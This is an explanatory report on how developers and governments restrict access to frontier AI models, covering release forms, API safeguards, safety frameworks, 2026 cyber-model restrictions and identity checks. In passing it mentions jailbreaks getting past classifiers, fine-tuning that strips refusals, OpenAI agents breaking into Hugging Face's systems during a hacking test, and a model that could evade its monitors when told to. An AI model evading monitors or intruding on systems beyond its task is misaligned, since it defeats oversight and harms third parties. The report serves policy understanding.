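# Controlled Access to Frontier AI Models: How Developers and Governments Restrict Use, and Why the Restrictions Weaken

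## What controlled access is and where it came from

Controlled access is any arrangement in which a provider or a government decides who may use an AI model and on what terms. It applies mostly to frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models available at the time. A developer may keep such a model for its own staff, admit a short list of vetted customers, or sell to almost anyone and monitor their use. The restrictions are usually meant to prevent misuse, since a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's software can do so for an extortionist as well as for the hospital. Developers also have a commercial motive, because a model is worth more if competitors cannot copy it.

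In 2019, OpenAI held back a language model because it feared misuse, then gradually loosened its restrictions over the next few years. Tight restrictions returned in 2026, after models had become good enough at breaking into computers to alarm their developers and then the US government.

### Weights, downloads and the API

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of this file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

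The alternative is an API, or application programming interface. The model file stays on the provider's computers, and the customer's software sends it text and gets text back.

Most features of controlled access follow from this difference. Someone who has downloaded a model can copy it, run it offline, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, including ones that teach it to stop refusing. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says that downloads allow better research but that developers can hardly track misuse and users can more easily disable the safety controls. Licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta, whose licence forbade military use but whose open-weight models allegedly ended up in military applications. An API provider, by contrast, can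 change the rules for existing customers.

An API still reveals some information about a model. Solaiman mentions that outside researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the probabilities some APIs return with each word can reveal details of a model's internal design. These details fall far short of the weights, but they mean that an API keeps a model only partly secret.

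### The path of a request

Suppose a security firm wants to use a restricted model to look for flaws in a program. The details differ between providers, but the request goes roughly like this.

1. The firm opens an account. The provider can ask for anything from an email address to proof of who owns the company, and it can turn the firm away.
2. The provider issues a key, a long secret string that the firm's software attaches to every request. The key tells the provider which account is calling and which models that account may reach. The provider can cancel it at any time, or cap how much the account may ask for. Solaiman describes a common form of cap, an allowance that refills at a fixed rate.
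3. A classifier reads the incoming request. A classifier is a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden, and if it objects, the request stops here.
4. The model produces an answer, or declines to, since developers also train models to refuse some things on their own. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.
5. A second classifier reads the answer before the firm does and can withhold it.
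6. The provider's system writes the exchange to a log. Staff or software can search the log later for suspicious patterns, and what they find can send the provider back to step 2 to cancel the key.

So the provider can refuse a request at any of the first five steps, record it at the sixth, and revoke access at any time. Classifiers judge text, and a request to find a memory error in a program reads much the same whether the sender wrote the program or intends to attack it. Only the account has information about who is asking, and only the log shows what the same customer asked for over the past month. The key is a weak point because it identifies an account, not a person, so anyone who borrows or buys it gets in.

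Someone also chooses what the classifiers block. Solaiman cites a finding that the filter for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mostly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through.

A provider cannot take back an answer after sending it. A customer can collect millions of answers and use them for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities.

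### The range of release forms

Solaiman argued against calling models simply "open" or "closed" and set out a gradient of six forms of release, drawn from systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The table follows her order, but its downloadable examples are newer and come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Form | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
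|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even news that the model exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher when announced |
| Gradual or staged | Part of the model family first, the rest later | Slow or stop the schedule | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Filter, log, cut off | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Filter, log, cut off, set terms per customer | GPT-3 in 2020 |
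| Downloadable | The weights | Sue, if it can find the offender | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Very little | GPT-J |

The six forms do not quite make a single scale. Staged release is a schedule, and at each stage a developer may release an API or the weights themselves. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Much of what people now call controlled access is a gated API.

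Developers can also gate downloads, but this is a much weaker control. On Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), users often need only agree to share a username and an email address, though some developers ask for more information or require users to accept particular terms. Solaiman calls gating technically unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with each other, but allows that it still presents some obstacle. Weights can also leak before their planned release. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and meant to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. For models that cross a danger threshold but have clear scientific value, *Beyond the Binary* suggests limiting downloads to credentialed researchers, though a single researcher who shared the file would end the restriction for everyone.

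Access also varies in depth. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels for outside testers rather than customers. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read answers. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as word probabilities. With white-box access, the tester can see all of them and fine-tune the model. Special interfaces can give testers some of this deeper access without handing over the weights.

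### Shevlane's case for structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gave a name to the argument for keeping models behind an interface. A developer can share a model as information, by giving people the file, or as a tool, by letting them use it without giving them the file. Structured access means sharing the model as a tool, with two kinds of controls. The first limits what people may do with the model and how much they may use it. The second stops users from modifying or reconstructing the system. This protects the first, because a user who can rebuild the model can ignore every rule about its use.

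In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary written for the research group GovAI, Shevlane presents controlled access as an alternative to publishing a model or locking it away, both of which he considers bad options. A developer who publishes a model usually can't know how people use it or stop them. One who locks it away prevents outside researchers from studying its dangers and leaves its useful applications unused. Shevlane also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are plain, it is too late to reverse them. A developer who keeps the model behind an interface can still narrow or withdraw access when harm appears. Outsiders can still do research this way, and Shevlane could point to studies of GPT-3's truthfulness and biases that they had done through the API alone.

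The argument is good as long as the weights stay secret and no equivalent model is freely available. Shevlane acknowledges that if others can easily reproduce a system, they can share it without the controls. A developer can help keep the weights secret by guarding its computers. It has little control over whether an equivalent model becomes available, because a competitor may train one and publish it, or partly match the original through distillation. In November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* quoted OpenAI as saying it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including from groups seeking to distil its models.

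When the second condition fails, the restriction can even put defenders at a disadvantage. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say OpenAI's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The strength of that complaint depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. If they lag by a year, the defenders who are granted access have had a year's use of a better model.

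### From GPT-2 to general sale

GPT-2 was the first real trial of these ideas, before Shevlane or Solaiman had written them down. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. The model could write reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects.

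OpenAI then published the family from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million parameters, or weights, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside partners. By August, four research institutions were studying the unreleased model, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, and OpenAI had drafted a standard legal agreement for such sharing. These institutions were trusted partners, meaning outside organisations given access to a model before the public, though the term only became common in AI some years later.

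OpenAI wrote at the outset that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and that it hoped to limit how many would and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. One of these groups, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, then released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica in *OpenGPT-2* while OpenAI was still withholding the original. The delay therefore gained OpenAI between six and nine months.

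When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a Cornell survey in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. But the absence of known misuse could have several explanations. The delay may have helped, the model may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it unnoticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Shevlane's paper classifies GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" rather than structured access. OpenAI was still giving out weights and could not have recalled any version once it was released.

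When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and offered access through an API, for which customers had to apply. OpenAI (2020) described a mandatory review before any application built on the model could go live, with questions about how open-ended it was, who its end users were and how the applicant would deal with misuse. The company gave three reasons for choosing an API: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and it could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do after publishing the weights. Because the safety and commercial reasons both favoured an API, it has always been hard for outsiders to tell how much each one mattered.

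By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, and let developers in supported countries sign up directly. Instead of selecting who got access, it relied on a list of forbidden content (including malware), a free content filter, monitoring for misuse and continued review of developers' apps before launch (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI now restricted use mostly at the later steps of the request path rather than at step 1. For the next few years, general sale through an API was the normal way to release a leading closed model.

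### The return of restriction in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let defenders repair what they could before such capabilities spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) briefly concedes Shevlane's limit, saying that this spread would not take long.

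Governments then began to restrict access too. A US directive on foreign nationals led Anthropic to take two newer models offline. Two weeks later, in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

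By November some of these restrictions worked very differently from those on GPT-3. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technology blog's roundup of the companies' announcements, describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can buy Fable. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic reserves it mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. The provider varies the classifiers and refusals by customer, so a jailbreak of Fable could get around the restriction, which was not possible when the public had no access to the model.

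### Who can restrict, and what each can see

Three parties can now restrict access: the developer, an intermediary and a government. They do not see the same things.

A developer that sells access to a model through its own API is in the best position to restrict use. It knows who holds each account, can read requests and answers as far as its privacy terms allow, and can retrain the model if the safeguards are too weak.

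An intermediary is a company, such as a cloud platform, that passes a developer's model on to its own customers. Glasswing partners, for example, could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or directly from Anthropic. When the platform opens the account and issues the key, the platform knows who the customer is, but the developer may see only traffic from the platform. The contract between them determines who runs the classifiers and keeps the log. The arrangement goes back to September 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services.

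A government is normally outside the request path, so it sees requests and answers only if a developer or an intermediary hands them over. It can test a model, approve a list of customers or forbid a sale, and its orders can bind every developer under its authority, whereas a company can bind only its own customers. The early frameworks gave governments little role. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that Solaiman and Shevlane both describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead. However, Shevlane noted that OpenAI alone decided what people could use GPT-3 for, and suggested that a neutral third party might take over such decisions, with government regulation to follow eventually.

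## Deciding which models to restrict and how tightly

Leading developers usually decide how to release a model by comparing its test results with capability thresholds, which they set in advance in a document called a safety framework. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability and triggers extra protections for any model that has it. The frameworks leave a lot to judgement, and the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview did not come from a threshold.

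### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

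Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The table uses the cyber wording that OpenAI adopted in 2025 and Anthropic's wording as of April 2026. A zero-day exploit is a way of breaking in through a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened target has extra protections against attack.

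| Threshold | A model crosses it if it can |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no person helping, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
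| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

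OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, though it still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Words like "many" and "significantly" are open to interpretation. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of CB-2, this model and many others already give "significant help", because they make any researcher more productive. Anthropic took the threshold to mean help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet that threshold, and said it would probably revise the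 wording. The narrower reading makes sense, since a threshold that ordinary office software could cross would be useless, but Anthropic was interpreting its own rule while applying it to its own model.

### Tests and sign-off

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can commission slower studies, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory work or evaluations by outside companies. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

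High scores can mislead as well. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one from memory. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview, which got close to full marks on many of the company's most objective tests. Anthropic then had to rely more on trends and on staff impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

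At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group also reviews a second report on how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Outside testers supply evidence to both companies, but neither procedure requires an outsider to agree.

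### The test of added risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people can already use. A dangerous model may add little risk if people already have an equivalent, so the assessment depends heavily on which existing tools are used as the baseline.

For example, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, while Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.483 and human experts averaged 0.221. From the same scores, someone who compares the new model with Opus 4.6 sees a modest gain and may conclude that releasing it changes little, while someone who compares it with the experts sees more than double their score and may want tight controls.

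A new model's measured improvement can also depend on which older model it is compared with. In another Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which was 2.3 fewer than the Opus 4.6 group (6.6) and 1.3 fewer than the group using the older Opus 4.5 (5.6). The gap between the two older models may not reflect a real difference in capability, because each group had only 10 to 12 people and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. Anthropic had said beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and no group came close to that.

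Developers can also fix the baseline to a particular year. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those available in 2023. A fixed year guards against drift, where each model adds a little to the last and no single release looks like a big step. But by 2026, the help attributed to a new model also includes help that older models already give. For access decisions, the better baseline is probably whatever a refused customer would use instead, which may be an open-weight model. The fixed year is still useful as a check on drift.

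OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This avoids keeping restrictions that no longer achieve anything. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If every developer had such a clause, one release with weak safeguards could lead all the others to lower theirs to just above that level.

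### Four ways to release a dangerous model

The most permissive option is general release with safeguards. Defenders do not have to apply for access, and the developer can sell to everyone. But the safeguards have to prevent misuse by anyone with an account, and safeguards strict enough to do that will also block some legitimate work.

A developer can instead release one model in two versions, with looser safeguards for vetted users. Most customers never need a working exploit, so the public version keeps most of its value. The developer trains only one model but has to run a vetting programme, and the public version still has the dangerous abilities behind its safeguards.

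Releasing a model only to trusted partners is a better choice when its safeguards are not ready. The developer has fewer accounts to watch and gains time to build protections for a wider release, but capable defenders who are not among the partners have to wait for access.

The last option is not to release the model, which makes sense if the developer doubts that even its partners could control it. Some danger remains because the developer's own staff still run the model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no customer was involved.

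### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, the first such review it had held. Tests then showed that the model could independently find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so in April Anthropic released it only to partners.

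Anthropic chose to restrict the model, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. The risk assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and found that catastrophic risks remained low. It had no separate category for cyberattacks.

In June, Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to behave as intended but had not designed it to be "safe for general use". Fable 5 had extra layers of protection, which Anthropic admitted were imperfect. Any customer could try to get past them until a US directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

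**GPT-6 Astra.** On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter security rules. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical on 1 September, and the company released it two days later.

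The main evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised the model but gave it no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections, but the experts then found that the build they had tested lacked some of the usual security features. It took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Breaking into the operating system took less than 12 hours.

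Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on what "hardened" means and how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

It is harder to tell whether the release itself was cautious enough. The 2025 framework had no standard for Critical safeguards and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified one. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revised framework. Two weeks later, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the existing approach. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59%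 for Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI found some new ones in its own searches and then worked to block them. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Outsiders cannot weigh all the evidence because OpenAI keeps the full safeguards report private.

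OpenAI also planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber tools only to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate set of advanced requests beyond the programme's intended scope, it fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue.

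### Why defenders should go first

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that cyber abilities serve both attackers and defenders. It matters which side gets them first, because if a defender finds a flaw first, the software's maker can repair it, and no one can use it against an updated machine again. A head start of a few months can therefore have lasting benefits, even if similar models later reach everyone. Defenders need some offensive functions during that head start, because a working exploit shows which flaws to fix first.

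The argument depends on whether defenders can finish repairs before the head start ends. A model may find a flaw in hours, but the product's maker has to write and test an update, and users have to install it. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into because some systems might still be unpatched.

Updates also show attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench simulates this by giving the model the repair and asking it to attack the unrepaired version. OpenAI built a second test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol. Once such models spread, organisations that install updates late may be worse off than before, so the head start has to be long enough for them too.

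### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer has reasons both to understate and to overstate the danger of its own model. Safeguards can be expensive and slow down work. OpenAI says its new security standards for research caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities, and can support calls for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Either motive could apply to the Astra decision, since the Critical finding delayed a flagship product but also let OpenAI announce the first model to reach its highest risk level.

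*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* says that self-assessment is fast but lacks independent verification, while legal thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. It recommends that an independent body certify the results. OpenAI acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

The rules are also vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they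 predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

The assessment also covers containment, the security that stops a model from being stolen or escaping. By its criteria, a company should set a measurable target for this security in advance and show why meeting it would keep the risk acceptable. That requires the company to state how much risk it accepts, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on this. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but its test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it gives no probability. Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers may be unable to show that they are prepared to contain risks as they emerge.

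## Choosing who may use a restricted model

A developer that restricts a model has to distinguish the defenders it wants to admit from attackers. It does this with know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before or during service. Banks run similar checks to prevent money laundering.

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models widened quickly in 2026. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. By December, an individual researcher with a passport and a paid Claude account could apply to use newer Mythos models, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

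### From application to removal

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a typical process for approving security workers to use its models with looser safeguards. An administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, but approval covers only the account that applied, so a company with several accounts has to apply for each. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

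The next step is an identity check. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Anthropic then considers where the customer operates and whom it works for. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists possible grounds for refusal, including the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or force the customer to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems more relaxed about this, since its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists defence and law enforcement organisations among the Daybreak programme's users.

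Applicants also have to explain what they want the model for. Anthropic asks for a description of defensive work, but for offensive work, such as breaking into a client's systems with permission, it wants evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A testing firm can point to an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year's business registration, two certified testers and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

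By default, the contract lets an approved customer use the programme only on its own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to do security work for clients needs separate approval. With that approval, its staff may run the model, but the clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

A customer's access tier determines how far the safeguards loosen, and it can matter more than admission itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers and reported how often the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary customers and 2.0% for customers in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only to the higher tier, completed 95%. Blue customers did gain help with other work, such as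 analysing malware.

Approved users also have to keep meeting the developer's conditions. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's individual users can lose access if they turn off certain account protections, and must then repeat the identity check and reapply. Both companies have also added requirements for customers they had already approved. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to get a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. Anthropic gave customers in its lowest tier until 15 December to stop using long-lived API keys.

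### How the programmes grew

Anthropic first gave access to a small group. The launch partners of Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one.

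In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, based in more than 15 countries. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

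In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program and began offering its Mythos models in the lower tiers too. The price also fell, to a starting rate of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI's programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, started with broader admission and added narrower tiers later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that it opened in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April. The April expansion would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. By September, OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The tenfold difference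 from Glasswing overstates how much more open OpenAI's programme was, since one organisation can have several workspaces and many of these users had only the lower tier.

By late 2026 the two programmes looked similar. The table shows their tiers as Anthropic and OpenAI described them.

| Tier | Who may apply | Intended work | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Multi-factor sign-in; no default limit on users |
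| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Background checks, company-controlled devices, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, reviewing code, checking repairs | Individuals need a hardware security key |
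| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Stronger verification; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Google has disclosed less about whom it admits. In July it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that the company had not published its selection criteria. The partners use the model through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives some partners exclusive access to its cyber models. The company says on the program's page that it uses "due diligence checks" to limit the work to defense or research.

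Unpublished criteria are harder for an attacker to prepare for, but they leave a rejected defender guessing what to fix. Publishing the criteria is probably better when the evidence they require is hard to fake. An attacker who knows that Anthropic accepts a listing in a public register of accredited testers still has to get into the register.

### Location, nationality and ownership

Rules about countries can depend on where a customer is, which citizenship the user holds or who controls the company. These need different checks, and a customer can pass one and fail another. Suppose a provider bars country X:

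- A citizen of X who works for a Dutch hospital in Rotterdam passes the checks on location and ownership but fails one on nationality.
- A Singapore company with only Singaporean staff passes on location and nationality, but fails on ownership if its parent company is in X.
- A French consultant at a French firm fails only on location, while visiting X.

A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet address, phone number and billing details. Users can disguise their internet address fairly easily, so an identity document may reveal a location that the address did not. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason the company might ban someone after verification. OpenAI also limits access to Daybreak by region.

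To check nationality, a provider needs a document that states citizenship. A passport does, but a driving licence, which Anthropic also accepts, usually doesn't. A provider could therefore verify every user's identity and still not know which users are foreign nationals, which would be a problem under a rule like the US directive of June 2026.

In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well as location. Until then, a company from an unsupported region such as China could get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. The new rule barred companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operated, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. Anthropic argued that the law in those regions could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

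This rule takes a lot of work to enforce because it covers indirect ownership. The provider may have to trace a customer's ownership through several holding companies, and a registration number doesn't necessarily reveal the ultimate owner. A fixed percentage is easier to apply than a general test of control, but an investor who owns only 40% of a company can sometimes control it.

### What identity checks cost

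Anthropic's identity checks began in April 2026, although they are often dated to June. The company said in April that it was using them in a small number of cases that suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June it published a revised privacy policy, effective 8 July, which covered facial geometry templates. These are measurements of a face that software uses to match a selfie to an ID.

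An Anthropic spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it was unrelated to the release of Fable or Mythos (The Next Web, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). By the autumn, applicants to the Cyber Verification Program also had to verify their identity.

An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images or train models on them. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but users have to trust a second company, and a leaked face template is harder to replace than a password. The Next Web reports that a security incident at Persona left about 2,500 files accessible, though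 it is unclear how sensitive they were. Discord, a messaging service, dropped Persona earlier in the year after its users objected.

The check is a small inconvenience for most people. Anthropic has said that it typically takes under five minutes, although the company doesn't accept scans or digital IDs. OpenAI requires more of individual Daybreak users, who need a paid plan and a hardware security key and must give up password sign-in and email account recovery. OpenAI warns that users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may be unable to recover their account.

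Providers also make verification mistakes. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told the users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

An identity check shows the provider that a real person holds the document, and makes it harder for someone the provider has banned to return under a new name. But the provider learns little about the person's intentions, so a criminal with a genuine passport and no public record would pass.

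### An illustrative example

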